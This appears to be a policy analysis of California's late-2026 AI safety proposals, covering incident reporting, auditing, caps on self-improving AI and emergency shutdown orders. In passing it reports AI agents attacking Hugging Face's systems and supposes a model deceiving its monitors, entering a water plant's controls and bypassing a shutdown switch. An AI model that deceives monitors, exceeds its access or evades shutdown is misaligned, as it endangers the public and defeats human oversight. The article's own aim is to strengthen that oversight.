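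The Carnegie study by Ziosi and others, published eight days before the GovOps report, treats this sorting as one of the choices California has to get right at the start, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Ziosi and colleagues expect such early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These two recommendations conflict slightly, since asking for more reports makes it harder to spot the important ones. Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES who would know this problem from other kinds of emergency, was one of the study's advisers.

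The state could first sort reports by facts that a company should know within a day, such as whether the model is still running and whether it can still reach anything outside the company. A report about Anthropic's model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications could then wait until Monday once the company had cut off the model's access. A report about OpenAI's agents would come first while they were still inside Hugging Face's systems, even though nobody was hurt. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report either fact, so the state would need to add both questions to its form as well as shorten the deadline.

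Cal OES would also need more people than the two it has for SB 53, including someone on call on weekends who can tell whether a failure has been contained or is continuing. Neither the governor's announcement nor Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions funding for the extra staff.

### State standards and assigned evaluators

Under the November report's proposals, the state would set baseline standards, instead of only holding each developer to its own framework, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In his order, Newsom had asked about verification against standards that an auditor judged adequate. The proposals would take that judgment away from auditors, which seems right because auditors who choose the standard can compete for customers by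 choosing an easy one.

The announcement applies the baseline to "all AI companies" without specifying whether that includes small firms that build products on someone else's model. It also doesn't name an agency to write the standards. GovOps is the obvious candidate, since it already has to approve auditors, but it would need staff who know which safety tests are informative and which ones a dangerous model can pass. It could avoid some of this work by adopting national and international standards, which the experts recommended consulting.

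GovOps would need similar people to license auditors. Under the report's proposal, the state could revoke the license of an auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise. GovOps could judge independence partly by reading contracts and financial records, but to show that an auditor is technically incompetent, somebody at the agency would have to be able to find the mistakes in its work.

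AB 1 would go beyond licensing by having the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. An embedded evaluator would know what records existed before anything went wrong, whereas METR's team arrived after the attack and at first received only part of the relevant transcripts. That knowledge would help Cal OES only if the evaluator could report to it directly, which Bauer-Kahan's summary does not address. SB 813 does not require auditors to give the state their findings about particular companies.

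Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. This would fix a weakness in the quarterly internal-use risk summaries, which now cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make.

The experts proposed only one source of money, the surcharge on audit fees that Lost Coast Outpost reported. That money would go to CalCompute, not to an examiner at GovOps or a reader at Cal OES. New York's approach of billing developers would fund such positions.

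### Limits on AI that builds its successors

The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The November report recommends letting the state cap the development and use of such AI, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report for including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's announcement describes a power to impose caps, which is weaker than a ban because the state could go years without using it.

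Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of a developer's computing power that could go to AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz. It would also set minimum spending on safety and security and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. The government could tighten or loosen the limits over time. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a separate package from state senators includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

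For a state agency, a cap on computing would be the hardest of these proposals to administer. The evidence would be the company's own records of what its chips were doing, and much of it would be open to dispute. For example, the agency would have to decide whether an AI agent is doing AI research when it fixes a bug in the software that trains the next model, and whether it matters that an engineer asked it to. The agency would need staff who could answer such questions consistently for every developer and then check the records. This work is closer to routine metering than to emergency response, so it would be an odd fit for Cal OES, and the governor's announcement does not assign it to anyone.

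Another problem with a proportional cap is that it would let developers with more chips do more of the work that worried legislators. If the limit were 10%, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for the restricted work, while a rival with 100,000 chips could use only 10,000.

### How a shutdown order might work

Under the November report's proposals, developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsweek reported that the experts envisioned several levels of intervention, which might range from stopping one agent's task or cutting a model off from the internet to switching off every copy.

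In the water plant example, the developer's safety team finds the model in the plant's control system at 3 p.m. on Friday 12 March. The company is the most likely to detect the danger first, though the plant's operators or an embedded evaluator might. If AB 1 were already in force, the company would have until 4 p.m. to tell an authority. If it told the county sheriff, Cal OES might lose hours, so the bill would work better if it named the agency's 24-hour warning center as the place to call.

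The developer is responsible for the next step. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies usually would not refuse, and OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without an order from California. The power matters when the company and the state disagree. For instance, the company might think that blocking the model's access to the plant is enough, while the state suspects that the model has got into other plants too.

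Under AB 1, Cal OES would then decide, while the governor's announcement gives the authority only to "the state", without naming an agency. By 5 p.m., Cal OES might have the company's account and whatever the plant's operators could see on their screens. It could ask Cal-CSIC whether other utilities had noticed anything similar. It would have no time for an investigation like METR's, so it would have to act on suspicion or wait.

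Cal OES could reasonably cut the model off from the internet for a weekend on weaker evidence than it would need to shut it down for every customer, because the cutoff does far less harm. It could then use the weekend to find out more, because the emergency orders in AB 1 could also make a developer disclose information about an incident. This power may prove more valuable than the power to restrict a model. An order to hand over the original logs does the company little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and Cal OES could issue it on 10 March, when the model had deceived its monitors but had not yet reached the plant. At present, a reviewer who doubts a company's account can ask for more information but can't compel the company to provide it.

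A developer that disputed a shutdown order could ask a judge to suspend it, though neither Bauer-Kahan's summary nor the governor's announcement describes an appeal. US courts have long allowed governments to act first in an emergency if the owner can challenge the action afterwards. In a 1908 case about spoiled poultry in a Chicago warehouse, the Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing. California could likewise make an order take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. If the developer ignored the order, Cal OES would probably have to send the attorney general's lawyers to court while the model kept running.

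A developer cannot switch off every copy of a model once its weights have been stolen or the developer has published them. A model that can hide its work from monitors might also be able to bypass the switch, which is a good reason for the repeated testing that Newsom asked about.

### What should trigger an order

Accounts of the proposal differ on what would trigger the state's power. In the version above, the company must first refuse to act. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026) quoted Politico's broader description, in which officials could intervene once they determined that a model was at risk of going rogue, a claim they could make about almost any capable model.

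There is a strong case for defining the conditions for using the power before granting it. A duty officer at Cal OES will decide faster and better with a list of conditions than with the word "dangerous", and the decision will be easier for a judge to review. Developers could design their controls around the list. Clear conditions would also make it harder for a future governor to threaten a company over an unrelated dispute.

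However, SB 53 shows that a list of specific triggers can be too narrow. Its definition of loss of control is clear enough, but it excluded the Hugging Face attack because nobody was hurt. A sensible compromise would be to define the triggers loosely for brief, easily reversed orders, such as disconnecting a model or producing its logs, and strictly for a full shutdown.

Others doubt that a shutdown power should be the main focus. An October CalMatters commentary, which appeared in Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), argued that California would need more than a kill switch to keep AI under control. A kill switch would plainly not be enough for an agency that might not learn of the danger in time to use it.

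### The incoming governor and the developers

Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, promised to seek early legislation on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reported. He added that trust in AI had to come from "verification, not pinky promises". His support matters more than Newsom's because Becerra will decide whether to sign any bill that passes and will propose the budgets of the agencies that carry it out.

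Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, responded for the company. He said he was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as the independent evaluation of models, without committing Anthropic to supporting a particular bill.

Among the other developers, the clearest reactions came from employees. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both AB 1 and SB 27 based on what he had heard about them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would back them, according to Mowshowitz. Neither was announcing a company position. Mowshowitz also endorsed both bills, though he expected legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1 and thought SB 27 would meet some very good objections.

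The praise that Newsom's office circulated on 19 November is weaker evidence, since the office chose whom to quote. One group, AVERI, works on outside auditing of frontier AI, which the report would make compulsory. It still made a useful request, urging Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers rather than wait.

### Staff, money and timing

AB 1 includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which Mowshowitz's guide lists but Bauer-Kahan's summary omits. Depending on its staff and budget, the center could become the standing technical body that California planned in 2024 and then dropped, or it could be the same two people at Cal OES under a new name.

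The proposed ballot measure would instead create a state AI commission to register companies, investigate and audit them, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. The official who ordered a shutdown would work alongside the people who had examined the company. Under the GovOps report and AB 1, by contrast, Cal OES would probably depend on auditors approved by GovOps and lawyers who answered to the attorney general. That can work, but the three would have to agree on procedures before the first emergency. The commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and neither Newsom nor Bauer-Kahan has publicly asked legislators for that money.

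Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, so the bills start with powerful backers. Legislators will begin work on them in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A bill passed that year would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force immediately. Cal OES may therefore have to handle incidents involving the newest models for most or all of 2027 under the existing law, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.
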